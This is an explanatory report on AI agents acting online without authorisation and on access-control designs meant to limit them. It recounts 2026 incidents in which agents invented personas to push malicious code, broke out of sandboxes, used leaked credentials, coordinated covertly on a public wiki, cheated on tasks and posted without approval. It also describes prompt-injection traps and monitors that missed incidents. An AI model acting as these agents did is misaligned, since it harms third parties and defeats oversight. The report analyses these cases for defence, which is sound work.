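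Tang may be right that nobody told an agent to write to Sebo. But PawLogic had built a system in which agents needed income and could email strangers to ask for it, so such emails arguably fell within the agents' mandate. It is also unclear who the operator was, since users set up the agents but PawLogic designed the conditions they worked under.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned an agent called Tom after discovering that it was contributing to articles. According to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, Tom's subjects included Constitutional AI, a method for training models. The agent then published several blog posts about the ban. In one, it defended its edits as well sourced and complained that editors had questioned whether it was "real enough" to have chosen the topics. Editors can use good sources to confirm that an article is accurate, but not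 to find out who will be responsible for the next one. After the ban, the agent could still write about the editors on its own blog.

Some operators decide in advance how an agent may present itself. In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from self-described AI agents (Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). The sender of the first, "Tenner", wrote that its operator had given it a server, $4.75 in cryptocurrency and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. According to the email, the operator had also forbidden it to pass itself off as the operator, fake documents, get around identity checks, or pretend to be a person when someone genuinely wanted to know. When a reader suggested that a person might have written the emails, Schneier replied "Possibly". The emails are therefore weak evidence of what agents do unprompted, though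 other people could check many of the obstacles they describe.

According to the first email, no site reached the point of asking for identification. CAPTCHAs stopped the agent on four Mastodon servers. GitHub refused its connection because it came from a data centre, and Hacker News let it register but hid its posts. A server running Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, deleted a post because the account was less than a week old. Email was easier. The agent set up a mail server without a phone number or its own domain name, and six of its seven messages got through.

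X, Reddit and Hachyderm all label bots, so Tenner's complaint was too broad in saying that there is "no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled" and that sites therefore treat honest bots no better than those that hide. But X's label requires a linked account run by a human, and an agent forbidden to use its operator's identity may have no such account to link. The operator could fix this by registering the bot herself.

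The second email described sign-up forms with traps for language models. Of 257 Lemmy servers that required a written application, eight had hidden or visible instructions aimed at bots. One form told any bot to ignore the rest of the form and answer 24 + 24. Another used invisible characters to tell applicants to list "safety" as an interest. These forms use prompt injection as a defence, though according to the email it works only on naive models.

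### What a human check proves

A human check can show that a person exists, that each person has only one account, or who the person is. Reddit began with on-device methods such as Face ID and passkeys, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. A passkey is a login credential stored on a device and typically unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. One person could use passkeys to confirm a hundred accounts, and Reddit concedes in its announcement, quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, that passing this check means only that "a human probably did something".

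Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to close that gap. Reddit has considered World ID, which uses a scanning device called an Orb and is meant to give each person a single credential. Limiting accounts per person matters more when agents can register them. Fortune (2026) reported that one researcher had his agent register a million users on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Government ID can also establish who someone is, but Reddit considers it the least private option and uses it where countries such as the UK and Australia require it.

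Passing one of these checks is poor evidence that an account's owner wrote a particular post, or even authorised it. The bakery owner could pass a check on Monday and leave her agent posting from the same account until Friday. Even if Reddit checked her before every post, she could paste in the agent's text without reading it. Huffman seems to accept this. In an interview quoted by Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, he said he wanted to know whether a human was using Reddit "regardless of the tooling".

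The checks are also a problem for people who need to stay anonymous. Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human* points out that people use Reddit to confess secrets, ask about sensitive subjects and report wrongdoing. Reddit promises that no checking service will learn a user's Reddit name or activity, and that Reddit won't learn the user's real identity. Checking only suspicious accounts affects fewer people, but a whistleblower whose account looks automated would have to trust that promise or risk restrictions. For most accounts, a passkey seems a reasonable compromise. Requiring ID from everyone would expose far more people and still wouldn't stop them from handing their accounts to agents.

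Small servers can avoid collecting identity data by having moderators read each application, but AI can write convincing applications. In *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess*, Kyle Kingsbury describes spammers using language models to apply to Mastodon servers, and sees no reliable way to reject all the spammers without also rejecting real people. Kingsbury didn't have the time or emotional energy to keep screening applications, knowing that a mistake could keep someone out of a community they had been looking for.

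## Accounts and posts that nobody authorised

In 2026, AI agents opened accounts, edited websites and published other people's images without being asked. The best-documented cases come from tests and training runs, where an AI company or a government institute runs the agent and keeps a detailed log, so investigators can compare the agent's task with what it did. But these agents often lacked some of the safeguards that a paying customer's agent would have.

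### Agents that opened accounts

In July 2026, the UK's AISI was comparing two versions of a hacking exercise. Each agent had to solve a challenge in a simulated computer network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. The instructions didn't rule out using the internet for other purposes.

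In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 came from one Mythos 5 agent's attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. One of the project's maintainers had to approve the change, so the agent researched them, invented several people, each with an account, and used these accounts to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

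Another GitHub user then called the code malicious. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent denied this and replaced the code with a new malicious version while publicly claiming to have fixed a mistake. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for their AI coding assistants to find.

The invented accounts outlasted the run that created them. The agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. A platform that checks people only when they register would not have checked the accounts again when this happened.

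AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the exercise. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms, and it helped remove what the agents had left behind.

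AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agent knew it was deceiving real people. At one point in its written reasoning, the agent judged it likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it apparently went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise. The answer matters for predicting what the model would do elsewhere, but the maintainer had to deal with the invented people either way.

Mythos 5 opened a real account in another company's test as well. Anthropic (2026) describes a hacking exercise, built by an outside partner, in which the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The prompt didn't specify which systems the model could attack. The model first tried to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address, and went looking for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to do so. When that failed,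 it got an address another way and opened an account on PyPI, the public library programmers use to install most Python software.

The model published three versions of a malicious package there, using an account that nobody had authorised, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the database of a security company that knew nothing about the test.

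Anthropic discovered this by searching old transcripts. It scanned about 141,000 of them and, on 30 July, disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered real systems. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident in them, a January intrusion that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

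### Posts on sites that ask for little or no registration

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that the public can edit, received about 20 edits in the decade before May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. That month, OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits by the agents. SiliconANGLE counts about 17,000 posts on the wiki and about 1,000 on other sites.

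The agents were working on timed research questions about subjects such as construction wages. These questions fit better with the web research task described in Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) than with a test of hacking ability, the probable purpose according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). OpenAI let the agents read websites but had controls to stop them from writing to most sites. Those controls show that OpenAI didn't want the agents to publish, whatever their instructions said about it.

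The agents got round the controls. They asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways of bypassing their restrictions, which helped them cheat on the task, according to the researchers' report quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026). Their activity also left a volunteer with a lot to clean up. A moderator noticed the clutter on 2 June and removed it, but from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they detected further deletions, they made backup copies for one another. Some posts discussed attacking the wiki or impersonating its moderators, though these posts don't show that any agent tried an attack.

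The agents used more than 3,700 names, and roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". These names were weak evidence of who ran the agents, because anyone could have chosen them. The timing was better evidence. The edits stopped on 22 June, soon after visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI had looked at the wiki, apart from one more burst at the start of July. OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own.

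The public learned about the wiki on 4 September from the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. They had started looking for traces of AI agents after an attack on the company Hugging Face in July. They asked an AI model which kinds of site agents might be able to write on, and it suggested old wikis, among other sites. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed. It denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

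Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that other people began finding more sites within hours. Five days later, the count had reached at least 12, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). Agents had made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. On simple text-sharing sites, they had exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

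AI agents requested one news page on Vanderbilt University's site tens of thousands of times. The university publishes a log of visits to its site, so the agents' queries appeared in public, including one that contained a person's access key. The agents could publish text this way without an account or a form.

OpenAI says it has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, but it is less certain when the activity ended. A later report found signs that agents may still have been active in September, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026). By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI cautions that a notification doesn't necessarily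 mean there was a serious security incident.

As well as posting their own notes, the agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. The links weren't publicly listed, so a stranger would have needed the address to find an image. OpenAI disclosed the posts on 25 September, on the page tracking its review of agent misbehaviour. It had worked with the hosting companies to remove most of the images and was still removing the rest.

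The images came from users who had let OpenAI train on their data. That permission didn't cover publication, and OpenAI called the posts "not an appropriate use of this data". It removes account details before training and says it can't link the images to accounts. This protects the users but presumably also prevents OpenAI from notifying the people concerned. The company wouldn't say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. It also didn't describe the task, so outsiders can't judge why an agent would have needed to upload a user's picture.

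### Agents that used credentials they came across

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a secret answer. OpenAI ran the agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It had set up the test to keep them off the internet and separate from one another, but they got round both barriers.

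On 10 July, an agent shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the public internet. They came from several accounts and gave both read and write access. Other agents used them to get into Hugging Face's own systems, where they obtained limited private data. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset on the site. Redwood Research investigated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

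Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible four days later, while investigating an alert about suspicious activity on its internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but that the people who dealt with a related outage in July didn't understand the significance.

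Agents used other people's credentials elsewhere too. In *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident*, Lacsina describes an agent that used exposed credentials to enter four more online accounts. Other agents found keys to an FBI crime-statistics service, including one on an obscure GitHub page, and used them to download data. This got round a limit on bots, but the harm was small because the statistics were public and almost anyone could have applied for a key.

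In June, an OpenAI model under test spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The model's written reasoning included the question of permission, followed by the argument that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because the wallet was public and anyone could steal them.

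That is a poor argument. Leaving a key exposed is careless, but it doesn't give strangers permission to use it. The platform's acceptance of the key doesn't give them permission either. If the bakery's agent found another shop's access token in a public file, it could post as that shop, though neither bakery would have authorised the post.

### A reply posted through lent access

In 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent did so, then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which cited internal messages and an incident report. The incident involved no stolen credential or new account.

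The agent evidently had the access it needed to post. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), its task was to analyse, and its reply was meant only for the engineer who had requested it. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* also says that the engineer hadn't directed the agent to post. None of the three reports mentions an instruction forbidding it. Under the distinctions used in the bakery example, the post was outside the agent's mandate but not expressly forbidden. If the engineer had asked the agent to "deal with" the question, a public answer would have been much easier to defend.

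The advice was wrong. An employee followed it, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta treated this as a "SEV1" incident, the second-highest level on its scale. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, stressed that the agent had only answered a question, that a notice identified it as a bot, and that the engineer who followed the advice could have checked it first. All of this may be true of the answer's content, but the agent also determined who would read it. If the answer had gone only to the engineer who requested it, that engineer would have had a chance to catch the mistake before a colleague acted on it.

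### Testing the explanations

AISI and OpenAI both name difficult tasks as a cause. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because an agent that has solved its task has little reason to ask for help. But agents that were stuck also kept working for longer, and some tried increasingly risky methods.

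Some agents continued after finding the secret answer because they had read about the test online and wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. So an agent can treat a task as unfinished when its operator would already accept the result.

In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. In others, the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed. The Meta agent had only a routine question to analyse. Difficulty therefore seems to raise the risk of overstepping, but giving agents only easy tasks wouldn't remove it.

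Internet access made the agents' actions possible but doesn't explain why they took them. AISI opened the connection on purpose, Anthropic's partner left it open by mistake, OpenAI allowed its research agents to read from the internet, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had tried to block access. Blocking it properly would probably have prevented all of these incidents, and Anthropic says this about its own. That remedy works well for a laboratory but not for the bakery owner, whose agent needs a connection to post.

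The lack of stated limits is the explanation that matters most to her, because she writes the instructions. AISI had assumed that models trained to behave well didn't need to be told to leave real people alone. Anthropic didn't specify in its prompts which systems were in scope. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, stating the user's consent reduced overstepping, which suggests that a few more sentences in the instructions might have helped.

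Anthropic tested something close to this by restarting its models partway through the recorded incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when given stronger hints that it was on the real internet, but its actions didn't meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

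Other agents noted in their own reasoning that their actions might not be authorised, then went ahead. One of the Hugging Face agents described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued because it served the goal. A written limit helps most when an agent doesn't know what its operator wants, and less when the agent can find reasons to ignore the limit.

Training may have produced some of this persistence. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one training run and that training then reinforced it. That run contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In another case, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website to download 24 years of hospital data, and the automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. Training on such scores can reward a model for bypassing access controls. Anthropic looked for a similar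 origin for Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence and found no single root cause. The tendency didn't increase during training, so OpenAI's explanation may not apply to Anthropic's models.

Agents also influenced one another. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused because it recognised that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. AISI's later agents picked up accounts that an earlier one had left for them. However, the agents in Anthropic's incidents each worked alone, as did the one behind the Meta post as far as the reports show, so an agent can overstep without encouragement from another.

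### How often agents do this

The published rates vary widely, even for one model. By AISI's totals, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In November 2026, it also reported how often its models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) that it had weakened for the test. Help Net Security published those figures in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also has a figure from monitoring for the earlier Mythos 5.1.

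| What the testers counted | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one action outside the test's scope (AISI) | Hacking exercise, open internet, cyber filters off | Mythos 5: 21%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 3% |
| Severely harmful actions (Anthropic) | Simulated hacking exercise with no solution inside the stated scope | Mythos 5: about 80%; Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| Scenarios in which the model used outside credentials or files (Help Net Security) | Deliberately weakened sandbox | Mythos 5: 39%; Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
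| Model outputs with unwanted actions (Anthropic) | Monitoring of Mythos 5.1 | Fewer than 0.01% |

The drop from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that the newer model is less likely to use a credential it hasn't been given, at least in that test. The share of Mythos 5.2 agents that take someone else's login while working on social media may differ, because the testers had weakened the sandbox so that there was something to find. An agent with a token for publishing posts and no access to other files may never come across a stray password, while one running in its owner's everyday browser might come across several.

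Ordinary products also have safeguards that these tests left out. Anthropic judges that the cyber filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two. It considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible for malicious code and break-ins, which those filters are designed to detect. But a cyber filter probably would not have stopped the Meta agent's reply, which was ordinary technical advice on a staff forum, or the hostile post that another agent published about a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library.

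A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings weren't real. They were right, and might have held back on the real internet, but Mythos 5 had also written that its surroundings weren't real before it uploaded its package to the real PyPI.

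The 0.01% figure looks reassuring partly because it is measured per model output. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours and would have contained a great many outputs, so the share of whole tasks in which an agent oversteps could be considerably higher. The figure also includes only what the monitoring caught. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

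Evidence from outside the laboratory is mostly individual reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks agents completed in the same period. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, but such a case would be much less likely to appear on the list.

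## Permissions, approvals and credentials that limit an agent

An operator can't be sure an agent will follow an instruction, but she can choose which credentials it holds and what each one permits. Some of the agents that overstepped in 2026 had noted in their reasoning that they might lack permission, but continued. A limit is therefore more dependable when software outside the model enforces it.

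*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on limiting agents, distinguishes a grant from an approval. A grant delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive action or of an extension to the grant. The bakery owner might grant her agent permission to post about bread all week but require her approval for any post that mentions a customer.

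### Why ordinary OAuth fits agents badly

OAuth, the procedure by which an account holder approves an access token, suits programs whose actions are decided in advance by their makers. For example, a calendar program that requests access to flight bookings will use it to read flight bookings. An agent, however, plans its actions after it has the token. As Zhou and Zhang point out, it may discover a resource or switch tools only after seeing some results, so nobody can list in advance every permission it will need.

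An account owner has two easy but poor ways to give an agent access. She can let it impersonate her, using her password or browser session, or she can give it a long-lived key with broad permissions so that it never gets stuck. The figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite on shared keys and inherited logins suggest that most organisations do one or the other.

An ordinary token also can't adapt to circumstances. Its contents stay the same after a service issues it, as Ibrahim and Li (2026) observe in *Overlaying Governance*. They propose conditions that software checks at every request. For example, an employee could let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent is operating inside the company's network. They also want each agent to have an identity separate from its user's.

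OAuth lets an always-on agent keep the access it needs while the user is offline. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends OAuth instead of replacing it. Otsuka and colleagues go further and argue that agents need identity systems designed from first principles. That seems excessive for a bakery with one agent and one account, since narrow scopes and short-lived tokens would remove much of the risk. The argument is stronger for companies whose agents pass work to other agents, because OAuth doesn't track such chains.

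### Authenticated delegation, step by step

South and colleagues want a platform to be able to confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents and what that person has allowed. Their design uses OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets one service confirm a user's identity to another. For the bakery, it would work like this:

1. The owner logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for her to other sites. The provider issues a user ID token, the same kind that people already use when they sign in to one site with an account from another.
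2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the agent's maker does this automatically when she creates it. The agent receives its own ID token, which contains a unique identifier and can also describe the agent's abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to both ID tokens, for example through a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from a token's contents), and lists what the agent may do. It also has an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether she has revoked it.
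4. The agent sends its request to the platform with these tokens. The platform checks the signatures, confirms that the grant links this owner to this agent, and compares the request with the permissions.
5. Once the grant expires or the owner revokes it, the platform refuses further requests. She can then sign a new grant for the same agent.

Her signature makes the grant hard to forge. The platform can also require the agent to prove that it holds a private key, so that a thief can't use a copy of the grant. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a related proposal, recommends this kind of proof and advises against shared secrets such as passwords, which are more at risk in automated systems.

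Giving an agent its own token can prevent mistakes as well as fraud. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it as the doctor and gives it a record that includes a specialist's video. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the warning that some information is missing. If the agent had used a token that identified it as text-only, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

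An agent's identifier is still much less reliable than a person's. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies of it at once, and that an agent's instructions and tools can change while the model stays the same. A valid token can show that the owner authorised the registered agent, but not that the agent will behave as it did before.

The identity provider may also learn a lot about which services the agent uses. As an alternative, South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials, signed statements that a holder can show directly to a service while revealing only the necessary facts. An operator might prove that a real person is behind a bot without giving a name. But developers would have to do extra work to add the expiry and revocation that OpenID Connect already has.

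The scheme also depends on platforms agreeing to check delegation tokens. If the bakery's social network accepts only ordinary OAuth tokens, the owner needs another program between the agent and the network to enforce the extra conditions.

### When an agent hands work to another agent

If the bakery's agent asks a second agent to write captions, the second agent needs to see photographs of the bread but has no reason to publish anything. Otsuka and colleagues give the general rule that each hand-over must narrow the set of permitted actions. The bakery's agent may pass on only some of the permissions the owner granted it, and the caption writer may pass on only some of those it receives. The OIDC-A proposal would have services validate the whole chain of delegations and recommends a time limit on each one.

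Cryptography can prevent an agent from removing limits on its own permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CAPMAS that uses macaroons, which are tokens that any holder can add restrictions to but nobody can remove them from. Even if a stranger's comment fools a caption-writing agent whose token doesn't permit posting, the agent can't change the token to allow it. Deciding how narrow the token should be is harder, and some systems leave that to a model, which can get it wrong.

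Narrowing each token's permissions doesn't automatically limit what the agents can do in total. If an agent with permission for five posts a day gives four helpers the same permission, none of them has more authority than the original agent, but together the five could publish 25 posts a day. The service that enforces the limit has to count all their posts against the owner's original grant. Some of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey keep this kind of running total.

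Nor does a narrow token make the helper's work trustworthy, since the first agent can still publish whatever the caption writer invents.

### A grant for the bakery

The bakery owner could write the following grant on Thursday morning:

| Part of the grant | Terms |
|---|---|
| Given by | The bakery owner, identified by her ID token |
| Given to | The bakery's posting agent, identified by its own token |
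| Account | The bakery's page on one social network |
| Permitted action | Publish a new post |
| Excluded actions | Replying, reading private messages, following accounts, changing settings, delegating to another agent |
| Quantity | Five posts in any 24 hours |
| Validity | One hour, from 9:00 to 10:00 |
| Approval | The owner must approve any post that names a person |
| Revocation | The service checks before each post whether she has cancelled the grant |

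An OAuth scope typically can't specify a daily quota or a rule about names. Another program would have to hold the social network's token and check each post against these limits before sending it. Zhou and Zhang describe several research systems that keep credentials away from the agent in this way. A scheduling tool could do the same if it offered the right settings.

Now suppose that a fault at 9:00 makes the agent try to publish one post a minute, and that nobody notices until 9:00 that evening. The most it could publish depends on which limits apply:

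| Limits in force | Most posts in 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Unlimited key | 12 × 60 = 720 |
| One-hour validity, without renewal | 60 |
| One-hour validity, with automatic renewal | 720 |
| Full grant, with the five-post quota | 5 |

The full grant reduces the maximum by a factor of 144, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the quota. Even if a program renewed the grant every hour, the quota would still limit the total to five posts. The quota's wording matters, though, because if it reset at midnight and the grant kept renewing, a fault that began in the evening could produce ten posts in 12 hours.

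The one-hour limit mainly protects against theft, because a copied token soon stops working. It is inconvenient for a bakery that wants to post at breakfast, lunch and closing time, because the owner would have to sign a new grant for each post. She will be tempted to let the program renew the grant for her. The limit would then still protect her from a thief who has only the current token, but not from a fault in her own agent.

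Scheduled posts are another gap. At 9:30 the agent might queue a post for Sunday, long after its one-hour grant has ended. Zhou and Zhang warn that delayed actions can run after their approval has expired, so the program should check the grant again when the post is due.

### What a scope cannot check

Permission to post allows an agent to publish both "Rain until four, so come in for soup" and a false claim that a rival baker poisoned his customers. Cutting the number of posts from 720 to five makes spam much less likely, but the agent could still publish the false claim in one of those five.

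Of the bakery agent's five earlier posts, the grant would have correctly allowed the opening hours and the rye photograph. It would also have allowed the voucher, because it names nobody and fits within the quota, even though a stranger planted the instruction. The result for the jibe at Hartley's would depend on whether the checking program treats a bakery's name as a person's name. The grant cannot prevent the agent from opening an account for an invented customer, because the agent doesn't need any of the owner's credentials to fill in a public sign-up form.

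The owner could add rules about content, but these are harder to enforce. South and colleagues distinguish resource scoping, which limits the accounts, files and tools an agent can use, from task scoping, which limits what it does with them. Ordinary software can reliably enforce resource limits because someone can list the resources. Plain language is better for describing a task, but a model has to interpret it, which South and colleagues consider too unreliable to use on its own.

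They suggest that a model translate the owner's instructions into precise rules for her to correct and approve. "Never mention other bakeries" might become a list of a dozen local businesses. Ordinary code would then block every post containing a name on the list, such as "Hartley's", but it would miss a post that called the same bakery "the place across the road".

Checking where text came from would help with the voucher. ToolFence, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, checks the source of sensitive values before it lets an agent use a tool. Such a rule could block any web address that first appeared in a stranger's comment, however the model had classified the offer. It wouldn't catch a libel that the model generated itself, so the owner also needs software or a person to check the text.

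### Asking the owner on her own phone

An agent that controls the owner's browser may be able to click an approval button that appears there. An out-of-band approval avoids this by sending the request through a separate channel, usually to the owner's phone. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is one standard for this. The program contacts the identity provider, the provider sends a request to the owner's phone, and the program receives a token only if the owner accepts.

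If the agent writes the summary she sees on the phone, it could describe the voucher as "a customer promotion" and leave out the link. SUDP, a protocol in Zhou and Zhang's survey, ties the approval to a standard description of the operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches that description. If the description included the post's exact text, the agent couldn't get approval for one post and publish another.

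In *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*, McConvey (2026) names the FIDO Alliance (the industry group behind passkeys) and the face-verification company iProov among the organisations building ways to verify agents and require human approval before they act.

Approval protects the owner only if she reads the request. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who get frequent requests start granting them without reading them properly. Older research on phones supports this concern. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of the Android users they studied paid attention to the permission screen when installing an app. In their online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. People may read more carefully when a post will appear under their own name, but there is little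 reason to expect them to stay as careful after dozens of requests in a day.

If the bakery's agent answers 200 comments a day and the owner spends 15 seconds checking each reply, approvals take her 50 minutes a day. Otsuka and colleagues judge that CIBA can't keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take.

The owner therefore has to choose which actions need her approval. South and colleagues suggest fixed rules for common cases and approval requests for anything the rules neither allow nor forbid. Janus, described in Zhou and Zhang's survey, similarly applies the user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining actions to an assistant that can consult the user. The bakery's rule about naming people would produce perhaps a few requests a week, few enough for the owner to read. But a program has to recognise the names, and if it misses one, the post will go out without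 a request.

### Withdrawing a grant

Revoking an agent's access stops the agent only if the service detects the revocation. The service can check with the issuer before every action, which is slower but makes revocation take effect at once. If it instead accepts a signed token without checking, a revoked token may keep working until it expires. That would be at most an hour with the bakery's one-hour grant, but could be months with a token that lasts a year.

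Delegation makes it harder to withdraw an agent's access. A delegated agent can continue after the agent that delegated to it has changed plans, as Zhou and Zhang note, and a cached copy of a document can remain after access to the original is lost. Some systems also let an agent hold the same permission through several independent authorisations. In one called VERA, the agent keeps its access while at least one of them remains valid. If the bakery's two partners had each authorised the agent and one withdrew her authorisation, the agent could continue under the other's. That is sensible when two departments share an agent, but it would surprise a partner who thought she had shut it down.

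Revocation also has to wait until someone notices the problem. A thief with a copied token may act long before then, so preventing leaks matters more. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

### Authority used for the wrong person

In spring 2026, hackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. The assistant was part of High Touch Support, a system that could send password reset links to people locked out of their accounts. The hackers told the assistant they had been locked out, gave it their own email addresses, and received reset links for other people's accounts.

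The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) reports that the Instagram breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, more than six weeks later. The true number may be lower because, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, Meta's count may include accounts whose rightful owners had used the tool. The hackers may have been able to read private messages and reach linked accounts.

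Meta and the press describe the failure differently. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that hackers asked the chatbot to send the code to their address, and it did. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the tool "functioned as intended" and attributes the failure to a bug in separate code, which did not compare the new address with the one on file. These descriptions can both be true if the chatbot passed on an address that the other code should have rejected. Ordinary code was the right place for that check because comparing two email addresses requires no judgement.

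A narrower scope wouldn't have helped, because the tool couldn't serve real customers without permission to send reset links. It lacked proof that the person asking owned the account. Authenticated delegation wouldn't easily supply that proof, because someone who is locked out may be unable to log in and sign a grant. Account recovery needs other evidence, such as control of an email address already on file.

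Two-factor authentication, a separate control that requires a second proof such as a one-time code, protected many people. A hacker with a reset link could get into only the accounts that didn't have it switched on. This matters to the bakery owner even if she never uses an agent or carefully limits the one she uses, because a platform's agent may have the authority to give her account to someone else.

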